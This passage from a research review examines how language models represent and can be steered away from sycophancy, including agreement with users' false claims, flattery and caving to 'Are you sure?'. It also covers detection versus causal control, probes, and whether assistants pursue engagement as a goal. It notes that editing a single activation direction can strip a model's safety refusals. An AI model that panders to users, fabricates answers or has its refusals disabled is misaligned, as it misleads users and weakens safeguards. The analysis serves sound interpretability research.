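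The two kinds of agreement differ in whether the repeated statement is true, so a general representation of truth and falsehood could produce the split between them even if the model has no feature for pandering. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception. They also took their readings from finished replies, so the readings can't show what led a model to agree.

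Steering is better evidence that the behaviours are separate. Because of how the researchers chose the questions, the unsteered model accepted nearly every true claim and almost no false ones. Adding the vector for sycophantic agreement made it accept more false claims, with little effect on genuine agreement or praise. The researchers measured this selectivity by dividing the change in the intended behaviour by the larger of the changes in the other two. Across three models, the average ratio ranged from 6.8 to 26.3 for sycophantic agreement, from 6.7 to 17.2 for genuine agreement, and from 11.5 to 36.8 for praise. Steering stayed selective after they removed from each vector whatever it shared with the other two. Their test of praise was narrow, however, because the model had to complete "you are" with an adjective.

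The effects were much smaller on questions that real users often get wrong, such as what lies beneath Denver Airport. Without steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation 49.8% of the time. Subtracting the vector for sycophantic agreement lowered this rate by 4.5 percentage points and adding the vector raised it by 2.9, while genuine agreement changed by at most 0.2. The vector was still selective, but about 45% of the replies remained sycophantic even with a multiplier eight times as large as in the main experiments.

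Other researchers have steered "sycophancy" with a single vector. This is consistent with these results, because one vector can increase two behaviours that have separate causes. Suppose praise is the direction (1, 0) and sycophantic agreement is (0, 1). A vector built from examples that contain both would point along (1, 1), and adding it would increase both behaviours even if neither depended on the other.

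### Three possible reasons to agree

People can agree out of warmth, to win favour or to avoid an argument. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, looked for counterparts of these three motives in Gemma-2-9B. They wrote system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation) for three personas, which they call passive affiliative, strategically ingratiating and defensively conflict-avoidant. The model responded to the same 948 social-pressure situations under each persona and under a neutral prompt. For each situation, the researchers subtracted the neutral activation from the persona's, which removed most of the situation's own effect.

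From layer 14 onwards, linear probes identified the persona perfectly. Language models that saw only the text of the replies, and chose among five conditions, were right about 58% of the time. This comparison favours the probes, because each persona had its own system prompt, which left traces in the activations. In a further test without personas, where only the situation created the pressure, probes still reached 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. However, the situations themselves differed, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have detected regularities in the text rather than anything like a motive.

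Under the neutral prompt, the model's activations at layer 18 were closest to those of the conflict-avoidant persona in 84.7% of comparisons, but 54.2% of its replies most resembled those of the ingratiating persona. The researchers infer that the model has a conflict-avoidant state by default and expresses it in a more sociable style.

These figures are too weak to support that inference. The comparison included only the three sycophantic personas, so every neutral activation had to be matched to one of them. In the same study, a clustering algorithm put the neutral activations in a separate group that did not overlap with any persona's. The conflict-avoidant persona produced hedged, cautious replies, and its activations may have been the closest to those for ordinary answers. The neutral replies also scored much lower on sycophancy than the personas' replies, about 0.35 compared with 0.79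 to 0.99. The figures do show that ranking the personas by similarity in activations can give a different order from ranking them by similarity in text.

Jain and colleagues also searched for the attention heads that produce each kind of agreement. Each layer has several of these components, which copy information from earlier tokens into the activation at the current token. Of the 96 heads they tested, 26 mattered more for the warm persona than for ingratiation or conflict avoidance, and none mattered selectively for either of those. Even the warm persona did not depend heavily on its heads, since disabling the most important ones together had less than 5% of the effect of disabling the whole layer.

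The results for the directions were similar. Adding a persona's eight main directions to neutral runs reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour for ingratiation, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. But removing the main directions from runs with the persona had less than 7% of the effect of zeroing the whole activation. The directions can produce much of the behaviour, but the model can also produce it without them. The three personas' strongest directions were nearly parallel, and the personas differed in weaker components. In this one model, the results look more like a common tendency with three variations than three independent causes.

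### How a stated opinion changes the answer

The personas came from instructions, whereas users more often induce sycophancy by stating an opinion. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models multiple-choice questions along with a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert made little difference, although an expert's opinion should have carried more weight if the models had treated it mainly as evidence about the right answer. Attributing the opinion to someone else reduced agreement in all seven models.

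Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to see where the user's opinion took effect. A model normally converts only its last layer's activation into scores for possible next tokens. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, which shows what answer the model would give if it stopped there. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neither the correct answer nor the user's had a clear lead in the early layers. The user's answer took the lead at around layers 16 to 19, and the model's predictions with and without the opinion diverged more broadly in the final layers. The researchers describe sycophancy as a shift in the preferred answer followed by a deeper change in the model's representations.

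The logit lens shows when a preference becomes visible but not what caused it. To test causes, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, save an activation from one run, and substitute it for the corresponding activation in the other. If the answer changes, the activation carried information that affects it. Unlike steering with a very large vector, patching uses values the model has computed.

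When Wang and colleagues patched an activation from the prompt without an opinion into the run with one, Llama's sycophancy fell by 36%. The reverse patch raised sycophancy to 47% on prompts that contained no opinion. However, the researchers patched layer 32, which is Llama's last. The model computes its answer directly from that activation, so replacing it would change the answer no matter where the opinion had entered. The experiment confirms that the last layer holds the sycophantic answer but doesn't show how it got there.

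*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) follows the user's opinion from an earlier point in the process. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly on its own but incorrectly after the user stated a wrong opinion. This is a stricter standard than Wang and colleagues' agreement rate, which counts every question. Llama changed its answer on 32.8% of the questions it reliably got right, even though the researchers tried all three wrong options on each.

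The design adds a prompt that contains no opinion but swaps two answer labels. For example, if helium is the correct answer and moves from D to B, a model that reads the options properly should switch to B. The model also switches to B when a user wrongly recommends hydrogen, which is labelled B in the original question. Comparing the two cases separates the process that finds an answer from the influence of the opinion.

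For each patch, the researchers measured how much of the original preference it restored. Let Δ be the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one. The share restored is:

(Δ after patching − Δ in the changed run) / (Δ in the plain run − Δ in the changed run)

Suppose Δ is 4 in the plain run and −2 once the user states an opinion. A patch that raises Δ to 1 reverses (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or half, of the drop.

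They patched the activation at the final token of the prompt, one layer at a time. With the labels swapped, patches before layer 17 of Llama had almost no effect, so the model evidently forms its answer from that layer on. With a stated opinion, patches began to have an effect at around layer 12, so the opinion had reached the final token several layers before the model formed an answer. The logit lens does not show this because the information is not yet in the form of an answer. The shift that Wang and colleagues saw around layers 16 to 19 is a later effect of this information about the opinion.

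Chen and colleagues then patched individual attention heads. A small group of early heads had an effect only when the user had stated an opinion, while a group of later heads had an effect whether or not the user had stated one. Replacing the output of four early heads with their output from the plain run reduced the share of sycophantic answers among those selected from 100% to 13.5%. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion was spread across more heads.

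The early heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's preferred answer rather than the answer itself. Moving a later head's output into an unrelated question made the wrong answer from the original question much more likely. Moving an early head's output had about a fifth of this effect. The evidence therefore best supports a sequence in which early heads mark the answer the user prefers, and later heads, which would otherwise retrieve the correct answer, retrieve the marked one.

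This mechanism does not depend much on how the user expresses the opinion. The researchers tried free-form questions, opinions given in a second message, and descriptions such as "the lightest and most abundant element" in place of "hydrogen". In all three cases, eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same as in the original test, and the early heads' effects correlated with their original effects at 0.73 to 0.86.

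When the user objected without proposing an answer, for example by asking "Are you sure?", only four of the top ten heads were the same, and the correlation fell to 0.27. Several of the heads that mattered only for this kind of pushback carried the model's original, correct answer. Chen and colleagues suggest that these heads suppress that answer, but their evidence for this comes from probes and is less certain than the difference between the two sets of heads. This kind of pushback changed 38.6% of Llama's answers to questions it reliably got right but only 0.8% of Gemma's, which left too few cases to trace in Gemma.

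Even sycophantic agreement has at least two partly separate mechanisms in Llama. Chen and colleagues tested only users who recommended a wrong answer, so the early heads that carry a user's stated opinion could carry correct opinions just as well. That would fit the measurements by Vennemeyer and colleagues, who found nearly identical directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement in the early layers. If the heads do carry both, disabling them could also stop a model from using a correct hint.

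Training as an assistant appears to have strengthened a role that the heads already had in the base model, as with the features for being addressed by someone. Seven of the ten most influential early heads in the instruction-tuned Llama were also among the top ten in its base version. The training more than doubled the average effect of the ten strongest, from 0.051 to 0.116, but barely changed the heads that retrieve answers.

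### A few neurons or features

Other researchers report that they can reduce sycophancy by changing a small part of the model, which suggests a more compact cause. O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, trained a probe on SAE features to distinguish sycophantic replies from others in two Gemma-2 models. They used its weights to select about 3% of neurons, then trained the model on non-sycophantic replies while allowing only the connections of those neurons to change. One set of tests measured how often the model chose the answer that matched the user's stated views over the alternative:

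| Subject of the questions | 2-billion model before | After | 9-billion model before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-processing research | 91.3% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 83.4% |
| Philosophy | 90.4% | 50.2% | 98.7% | 60.8% |
| Politics | 50.2% | 79.6% | 74.2% | 86.1% |

The paper's text reports a reduction on all three subjects, but its results show a large increase on politics. If the training had weakened a single cause, it should have produced reductions on all three. Random choices between two options would also give the smaller model's 50% on the other two subjects, so that model may have lost a preference without becoming better at judging the questions.

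The selected neurons may not have caused the original behaviour either. O'Brien and colleagues chose them because they helped a probe predict sycophancy, not because ablating them reduced it, and a feature that predicts a behaviour doesn't necessarily cause it. When they selected neurons using a probe on the raw activations, which had very different weights from the first probe, training produced the same pattern, including the increase on politics. The experiment shows that changing a small part of a model can greatly alter its sycophancy, but changing other small parts might have worked too.

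Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, compared replies at seven levels of sycophancy instead of only comparing sycophantic replies with neutral ones. They had a model rewrite each reply three times to make it progressively more sycophantic and three times in the opposite direction. From an SAE with 65,536 features for layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they kept the features whose average activation never fell from one level to the next on either side of neutral. They call these cascading linear features.

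A simple classifier using these features distinguished sycophantic, neutral and opposing replies with 98.3% accuracy, and scored 98.3% to 100% on three kinds of question it had not been trained on. A comparable classifier built without the selection step also reached 98.3% on the original data, but only 90.0% to 96.7% on the new questions. Gemini models that read the text reached 54% to 64% on the original data. The comparison with Gemini is less impressive than it looks because the "neutral" replies had an average rating of 6 on a sycophancy scale from −10 to 10, so a judge could reasonably call many of them sycophantic and be marked wrong.

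The features also influenced the model's replies. Setting the sycophantic ones to zero gave an average sycophancy score of 0.33 on 50 prompts. The best system prompt gave the same score, and steering with persona vectors, a type of difference-in-means vector for character traits, gave 0.43. A judge model checked each reply for three signs of sycophancy (validating the user, being indirect, and accepting the user's framing), and the score is the proportion it found. None of these signs directly tests whether the model repeats a factual error.

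The method was also unlikely to separate kinds of sycophancy. An instruction to make a reply more sycophantic can add flattery, eagerness and agreement at once, and the method selects any feature that rises with one of them. Bohacek and colleagues checked seven attributes, including overt flattery, submissive language and conforming to the user's beliefs. The combined strength of the selected features correlated with five of the seven at 0.26 to 0.75, compared with 0.08 to 0.21 for random features. Automatic labels for individual features ranged from formal honorifics to grandiose claims of authority in role play. The selected features seem to cover several related behaviours, which can be useful for reducing those behaviours together.

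The compact results therefore conflict less with the evidence for separate mechanisms than their titles suggest. A cause can involve few components and still be specific to one behaviour, as with the four heads that carry most of a stated opinion in Llama. One intervention can also reduce several behaviours that have different causes. The studies disagree more about how much the behaviours share. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the directions for praise and agreement were almost at right angles, whereas Jain and colleagues found a strong common direction across three personas. But all three personas were instructions to accommodate the user, so some overlap was likely.

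Researchers could compare the accounts directly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where they have already built vectors for praise and agreement, traced stated opinions and found cascading features. They could set the cascading features to zero and separately measure flattery, agreement with a wrong opinion, and backing down when asked "Are you sure?" If all three fell by similar amounts while genuine agreement stayed the same, the features would be a better candidate for a common cause. If only flattery fell, "sycophancy" would be too broad a label for them.

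## Whether a feature that detects a behaviour also controls it

O'Brien, Bohacek and their colleagues had to change the model to find out whether the neurons and features that predicted sycophancy also affected its replies. A feature can be related to a behaviour in three ways, and none of them guarantees the others:

- Correlation: the feature's reading is higher when the behaviour occurs than when it does not. A detector needs only this.
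- Sufficiency: adding the feature makes the behaviour appear on inputs where it would normally be absent.
- Necessity: removing the feature makes the behaviour disappear on inputs where it would normally occur.

Researchers usually measure how often a behaviour occurs, so in practice sufficiency and necessity are matters of degree.

### A worked example

Suppose a model's reply is sycophantic exactly when one number in its activations, a, exceeds 1. Another number, b, is twice a in every conversation researchers have collected, but the later layers don't use b. A detector that flags a reply when b exceeds 2 makes no mistakes on these conversations, so its AUROC is 1.

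| Situation | a | b | Detector | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply | 0.5 | 1 | no flag | not sycophantic |
| Sycophantic reply | 1.5 | 3 | flag | sycophantic |
| Ordinary reply, with 3 added to b | 0.5 | 4 | flag | not sycophantic |
| Sycophantic reply, with b removed | 1.5 | 0 | no flag | sycophantic |
| New kind of conversation | 1.5 | 1 | no flag | sycophantic |

Adding 3 to b triggers the detector but doesn't change the reply. Removing b doesn't change the reply either. In the last row, the detector fails without any intervention because b no longer follows a in the new conversations. Collecting more conversations like the original ones would not have revealed this, since a and b always agree in them.

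A difference-in-means vector would do better. Subtracting the ordinary reply from the sycophantic one gives (1.5, 3) − (0.5, 1) = (1, 2). Adding this vector to the ordinary reply makes that reply sycophantic. The sycophantic reply lies exactly along the vector, so ablating the vector from it leaves (0, 0), which is not sycophantic. The vector therefore passes both tests, even though four fifths of its squared length lies along b, which has no effect.

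Steering a feature can produce a behaviour that the feature doesn't cause in normal use. Suppose a model's replies turn sycophantic when an internal number, c, exceeds 10, but c stays below 1 in every real conversation. Adding 12 to c would produce sycophancy every time, but removing c would not change the sycophancy that users see, because c never gets high enough to cause it.

Real probes can fail in the same way as the detector on b. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines truth probes fitted to a model's conversations with an ally, where truth always coincided with another variable. These probes failed in conversations with a rival, whom the model never answered truthfully. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation identified the truth perfectly, but adding its direction in small amounts had no consistent effect on how truthfully the model answered the rival.

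### Detection without control

A model that makes up facts about something that doesn't exist may still represent it as unfamiliar. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B, a small model from Google, 50 questions about real things and 50 about invented ones, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" The model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. Yet a probe distinguished the two sets of questions with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards.

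Attempts to make the model decline to answer by strengthening this signal failed. The difference-in-means vector between the two sets also separated them perfectly, but adding it made the model decline less often. Amplifying an SAE feature for unfamiliar names by up to 50 times did not change the number of refusals, and neither did disabling the 500 neurons that best distinguished the sets.

To compare detection with control, the researchers built a second direction from the model's output vocabulary. Each token has a direction in activation space that makes the model more likely to write it. They averaged the directions for tokens that often begin a refusal, such as "No" and "cannot", and subtracted the average for tokens such as "Yes". The difference-in-means detector had a cosine of −0.06 with this refusal direction. Another detector, built from tokens such as "Unfortunately" and "Paris",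 had a cosine of 0.12 with it. Unrelated directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

The angle was a poor guide to what a model does. It was between 78° and 83° in all four models tested, but Llama 3.2-1B declined every question about an invented thing, while Gemma mostly fabricated answers. Galeone and colleagues also studied whether Gemma wraps JSON data in code-block markers. One direction detected the markers and, when added, removed them from every reply. A difference-in-means detector of the same behaviour was nearly perpendicular to that direction. The researchers conclude that the angle does not predict whether a behaviour can be steered. Many directions can detect the same thing, and the cosine between their two detectors for invented names was only 0.11.

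The detector gave more control than the paper's title suggests. Adding the vocabulary-based detector reduced fabrication from about 70% to 40%, and the model still answered all the real questions. Rotating this detector 15° towards the refusal direction raised refusals of plausible invented names, such as the Treaty of Valmora, from 13% to 60%, and the model wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions. However, the researchers chose 15° after testing only 20 invented names. On those names, the model refused 90% of the time with the rotated detector and 85% with the original, so the rotation itself may have contributed little.

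Their detectors also distinguished kinds of question rather than kinds of reply. An AUROC of 1.000 shows that the model represents whether a name is familiar, but not that its activations indicate which of the invented names it will make up facts about.

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on medical triage, using 400 short patient cases, 144 of which doctors had judged hazardous. Qwen 2.5 7B recognized 65 of the hazards and missed 79, although a probe on its activations distinguished hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers then tried to correct the misses, both in Qwen and in Steerling-8B, a model that routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts.

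| Intervention | Misses corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen: raising 20 SAE features associated with hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: adding the difference between recognized and missed hazards, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: the same vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Steerling: suppressing concepts associated with hazards | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: suppressing random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

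Even the best intervention left 76% of the misses uncorrected. The result for SAE features is the least informative, although it looks the most striking. The SAE was trained on only 62,662 tokens, all from the same 400 cases, and used an average of 1,455 features per token, compared with fewer than 300 in Anthropic's much larger dictionaries. Raising random features also had no effect, so the intervention may have been too weak to change any reply.

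The probe's score may also overstate how well the model's internal features distinguish hazardous cases from the rest. A doctor wrote 200 of the cases, and 132 of them were hazardous. The other 200 were messages from real patients, and only 12 of those were hazardous. A probe that detected only which group a case came from would already have an AUROC of about 0.83. Basu and colleagues also report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its output, but they calculate it by subtracting the share of hazards identified in the output from the AUROC. These measures aren't directly comparable, because a detector can rank cases almost perfectly and still miss many hazards if its threshold is high.

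Comparing two features is fairer when both come from the same layer and SAE. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, made such a comparison in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. The model acted as an agent in 50 scenarios and could run code, search the web, handle files or ask the user for help. Yap fitted probes for several traits to prompts that encouraged or discouraged them. The probes accounted for 79.2% of the variation in the labels for eagerness to use tools and 79.5% for willingness to take risks.

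Yap turned the probes' weights into directions and added them to the activations. At the best strength, the tool-use direction raised the average number of tool calls per scenario from 1.34 to 4.26. The risk direction never increased tool calls other than questions to the user. With it added, the model called no tools in 70% of scenarios, compared with 38% normally. Yap concludes that the risk direction predicts the trait but has no causal effect.

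That conclusion is too strong, because a direction that stops an agent from using its tools clearly has an effect. Yap judged success mainly by the number of calls other than questions to the user, which favours the tool-use direction. The risk direction had an effect of 0.40 standard deviations on the share of calls that ran code or wrote files, which is a measure closer to risk. This was similar to the tool-use direction's 0.45. The main effect for tool use was only 0.39 standard deviations, and 50 scenarios are too few to estimate an effect of that size precisely. The experiment shows that two equally readable traits can respond very differently to steering, but it doesn't show that one of the directions has no effect.

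### Why the best detector can be a poor steering vector

Yap's directions came from probe weights, which may partly explain the difference. Suppose flattery raises the first number in an activation by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, while message length raises or lowers both by the same amount. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, because this cancels the effect of length. Its weights are (1, −1), but flattering and ordinary messages differ on average only along (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) to the activation would also lower the second number, which flattery does not affect.

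*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives the general form. The weights of an ideal linear probe are

w = Σ⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference-in-means vector, and Σ is the matrix describing how the numbers in an activation vary together within each class. The probe and Δμ point the same way if those numbers vary equally and independently, which is not generally true of activations. Yap did not test a difference-in-means vector for risk, so a better steering vector for that trait may exist.

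However, probe weights do not always steer badly. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct handles conflicting instructions, such as one to answer in JSON and another to answer in plain text. The direction that separated the cases best scored only 0.156 on the paper's measure of successful steering and caused refusals and repetition. The average of four probes, one for each type of conflict, scored 0.530.

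A probe's weights can also mislead researchers about which SAE features affect a model's answers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a truth probe down into SAE features and ablated different selections of them. The model's answers often didn't depend on the features most closely aligned with the probe. Ablating features selected by both activation and alignment changed the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as ablating those selected by alignment alone. Activation and alignment can therefore help researchers find candidate causes, but researchers have to ablate the candidates to tell which ones affect the answers.

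### Clear labels and misleading ones

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether features with clearer meanings are better for steering, using 90 SAEs for three open models (*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, ICLR 2026). They scored interpretability by how well an automatically generated description of a feature predicted which other texts would activate it, and scored steering in much the same way as Scherbakov and colleagues.

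The SAEs' rankings on interpretability and steering had a Kendall's tau of 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). This means that, leaving ties aside, the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, in SAEs that used about 50 features per token, and absent or slightly negative in those that used more than 500.

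The researchers then kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering by 52.52% over an earlier way of choosing features, but the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about zero. These figures compare whole SAEs, using an average over a sample of each SAE's features, so they don't show whether the clearly labelled features in one SAE steer better than its obscure ones.

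A feature's label can also be wrong in a way that a few steering tests would not reveal. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) compared automatic labels with what the features did in Llama 3.1 8B. A feature in layer 29 was labelled "references to coffee", but it responded to the token "coff", including in "coffin". When given the start of a sentence in which five people at a funeral "lowered the", the model normally continued with "coffin". When the researchers steered the feature strongly downwards, it wrote "casket" instead.

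In this case, the feature both detects "coff" and influences whether the model writes it, but its label is wrong. A researcher who had tested only sentences about coffee might well have seen the word disappear and concluded that the label was right. A feature labelled "sycophantic praise" could mislead in the same way if it responded to words such as "brilliant". Suppressing it would remove those words, but the model could go on flattering the user with different ones.

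Two more features, in layers 6 and 19, had the same label, "references to coffee", but responded to different words and changed the output differently. Another feature, labelled as referring to wine and coffee, responded to "cup of poison" but not to "coffee" alone. A feature with a label about climate change was active on 96.67% of tokens. Ronge and colleagues picked examples rather than sampling features at random, so the study shows that such errors exist but not how common they are.

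### How steering can succeed without revealing the usual cause

Large steering vectors can produce activations that ordinary text never produces, as with the number c in the worked example. Even a straight line between two ordinary activations can pass through unusual ones. If ordinary activations lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both ordinary, but the point halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), is only about 0.71 from the origin.

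In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a model's predictions followed a bell curve with a mean of 300 or 700. Steering in a straight line from one to the other produced a mean of 500 on the way, but the predictions were spread much too widely for a similar bell curve. This happened because the model's natural activations lay along a curved path, which the straight line left. *Why Steering Works* (2026) explains the damage from strong steering similarly, but it assumes, without measuring, that larger steps take activations further from their usual region.

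A vector can also change a model's outputs because of a trait that correlates with the one it is named after. For example, adding the empathy vector in Qwen3-8B pushes activations almost as far towards warmth as towards empathy. If the replies become more agreeable, the experiment alone can't show whether empathy or warmth was responsible.

Tracing the effect of a vector through the model doesn't fully solve this problem. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) found that 2,998 connections between components, about 4% of the candidates, were enough to carry the effect of a sycophancy vector. But the sycophancy that arose naturally from prompts also depended on information outside the vector. The connections show how the added vector affects the output, but the unmodified model may become sycophantic in a different way. Activation patching, which Chen and colleagues used to trace stated opinions,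 avoids part of this problem because it inserts values that the model has computed itself.

A feature can appear to control a behaviour because of how the test is designed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* describes a vector that made SmolLM3-3B favour either answer A or answer B, regardless of which one was sycophantic. Suppose a model gives the sycophantic answer 96% of the time, and that answer is A in half of the questions. A vector that makes the model always choose A lowers the score to 50%, as does the opposite vector, which makes it always choose B. In SmolLM3-3B, adding and subtracting the vector also both lowered measured sycophancy, so a test in only one direction would have looked like successful control.

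Steering vectors that work on average can also have no effect, or the opposite effect, on some prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied this using 36 sets of two-choice questions with Llama 2-7B-Chat. Earlier research in this setting had found that steering works well for some behaviours and poorly for others.

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that a vector built from one kind of sycophancy may not work as well on another. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a vector built from opinion sycophancy changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, but a vector built from factual sycophancy changed that rate by only 19. In Gemma-3-12B, the two vectors were about equally effective on both kinds.

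### What ablation adds

Ablation can show that a direction that detects and steers a behaviour is not part of its usual cause. An independent researcher built directions for refusal and sycophancy in several open models, and steering with each direction changed the corresponding behaviour. In Llama 3, ablating a difference-in-means direction for sycophancy reduced the behaviour, but ablating a probe's direction had no clear effect. In Gemma 2, ablating the difference-in-means direction for refusal made refusals 3 percentage points more common. After the researcher removed the largest source of unrelated variation from the data and rebuilt the direction, ablating it made refusals 17 points less common.

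The difference between the effects of adding and removing a direction can depend on why the model behaves as it does. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In one, the model refuses a harmful request because of its safety training. In the other, an instruction tells it to refuse everything, even a request to explain nuclear fusion. The researchers built one to five directions for each kind, then added them on harmless requests and removed them where the model would normally refuse.

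A single direction was enough to control safety refusals in both Llama and Qwen. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and ablating it made them stop refusing harmful ones. For refusals in general, even five directions did not give reliable control. In Llama, the benefit of adding more directions levelled off at about three, and ablating them did little to stop the model from refusing. In Qwen, ablation changed the refusals but also made many replies incoherent, so the directions probably carried information the model needs to write coherently.

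Ablating the direction for safety refusals did little to stop refusals the model had been instructed to make. Calling it "the refusal direction" would therefore overstate what it controls, even though it passes both tests for one kind of refusal. A label could be too broad in the same way if a direction controls agreement with a stated opinion but has no effect when a user merely asks "Are you sure?"

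A feature can contribute to a behaviour even if ablating it has no effect. Suppose a model gives a sycophantic reply when either of two copies of a feature has an activation above 1. Removing one copy changes nothing because the other is enough, but removing both makes the reply honest. Later layers may also reconstruct what the researchers removed. A negative result is therefore more convincing if the researchers have also checked that later layers no longer contain the information.

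### When detection, steering and ablation agree

Safety refusal is the clearest case where one direction passes both causal tests, but there is other evidence that detection and control can go together. Ronge and colleagues found a coffee feature in layer 18 that responded to coffee-related words in English, German and Japanese. Raising it made the model name coffee as its favourite drink, and lowering it removed coffee from a sentence about breakfast. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports directions in two small models that both distinguish languages and switch the output language, with controls to rule out general disruption.

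The objection about unusual activations also doesn't apply to every experiment. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines how a model arrives at the confidence it states. After the interventions in Gemma 3, the activations still had a cosine of over 0.99 with the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. This was within the range of variation between ordinary trials. Changing the activation at one token altered the stated confidence much more than a comparable change at the next token, which general disruption would not explain.

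Detection can help predict how reliable steering will be. Braun found that steering was more reliable for behaviours where positive and negative examples were further apart along the steering vector, and where the individual pairs of examples differed in similar directions. This is compatible with the failures of other detectors, because Braun measured separation along the steering vector rather than along the direction that best separates the examples.

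If a direction detects a behaviour, increases it when added and reduces it when removed, we can say that the direction contributes to that behaviour in the model and on the kinds of input tested. The claim is stronger if the effects occur at ordinary strengths, random directions don't have them, and the model's other abilities remain intact. For safety refusal, this means that someone who can edit a model's activations can use a single direction to remove much of its resistance to harmful requests.

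The same evidence does not show that this is the only direction that controls the behaviour. Three methods of constructing directions gave comparable control over safety refusals in Qwen, and two of them did in Llama. The evidence also doesn't show that every part of the direction matters, since the vector (1, 2) passed both tests although the model did not use b. To separate a from b, researchers would need to find conversations in which the two differ or change each one individually. The result also may not hold for a later version of the model, since Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of training Claude Mythos Preview.

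## How goals and instrumental sub-goals are represented

A direction can detect a behaviour, produce it when added and reduce it when removed, and the behaviour may still serve no goal. Researchers who report that a model "represents a goal" may have found any of three things:

- A goal as a concept: the activations carry the idea of wanting something. A model that reads a novel about a candidate in an election has to keep track of her ambition to follow the plot, but the ambition belongs to her.
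- A plan for the present output: the activations carry something about words the model has not written yet, and this affects the words it writes before them. The plan ends when the text does.
- A stable goal: the same target affects the model's outputs in many situations, and the model pursues it by different means when circumstances change.

Finding a concept or a plan inside a model is not enough to show that an assistant tries to keep people talking, because that would require a stable goal. For example, the direction for "genuine goal pursuit" against "reward hacking" in Scherbakov and colleagues' map comes from stories about agents, so a high reading may only mean that the text describes such an agent.

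### When a sub-goal should disappear

An instrumental sub-goal is something a system pursues because it serves a further goal. Someone walking to the station to catch a train should turn back once she learns that no trains are running. If she keeps walking, she had another reason to go there or was walking out of habit. Researchers can test a model in the same way, by changing the situation so that the supposed sub-goal no longer serves the goal and seeing whether the model drops it.

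Consider an assistant that tends to prolong conversations. It might do so because people enjoy this and are more satisfied, or because longer conversations count for something in themselves. Let s(r) be the satisfaction that the assistant forecasts for a reply r, and n(r) the number of further messages it forecasts. Suppose it chooses the reply with the highest value of

V(r) = s(r) + k · n(r)

The constant k is the weight the assistant gives to a longer conversation for its own sake. A real model might not compute such a sum, but the formula makes the two hypotheses precise. If k is 0, the assistant prolongs a conversation only when doing so pleases the user.

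| User | Reply | s | n | V if k = 0 | V if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkative | full answer | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Talkative | answer plus a question | 8 | 3 | 8 | 14 |
| In a hurry | full answer | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| In a hurry | answer plus a question | 5 | 3 | 5 | 11 |

With the talkative user, the assistant adds a question whether k is 0 or 2, so even thousands of conversations with such people would not reveal k. With the user in a hurry, it stops after the full answer if k is 0 and adds a question if k is 2.

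The assistant could also end every reply with a question out of habit, without forecasting anything. To rule this out, researchers need to test it with users who leave when asked a question but stay for anecdotes. An assistant that values long conversations should switch to anecdotes, while one with the habit should keep asking questions.

Ablation could also distinguish the hypotheses. Removing the assistant's forecast of satisfaction should stop it from prolonging conversations if it does so for the sake of satisfaction, but not if k is well above 0. Both tests can mislead when the forecasts are wrong, because an assistant that mistakes a hurried user for a talkative one will prolong the conversation even if k is 0. Researchers would have to check the forecast before treating a persistent behaviour as a goal in itself.

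### Planned rhymes

The strongest evidence that a represented target explains an output comes from a model writing poetry. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a model takes from one prompt to one output token.

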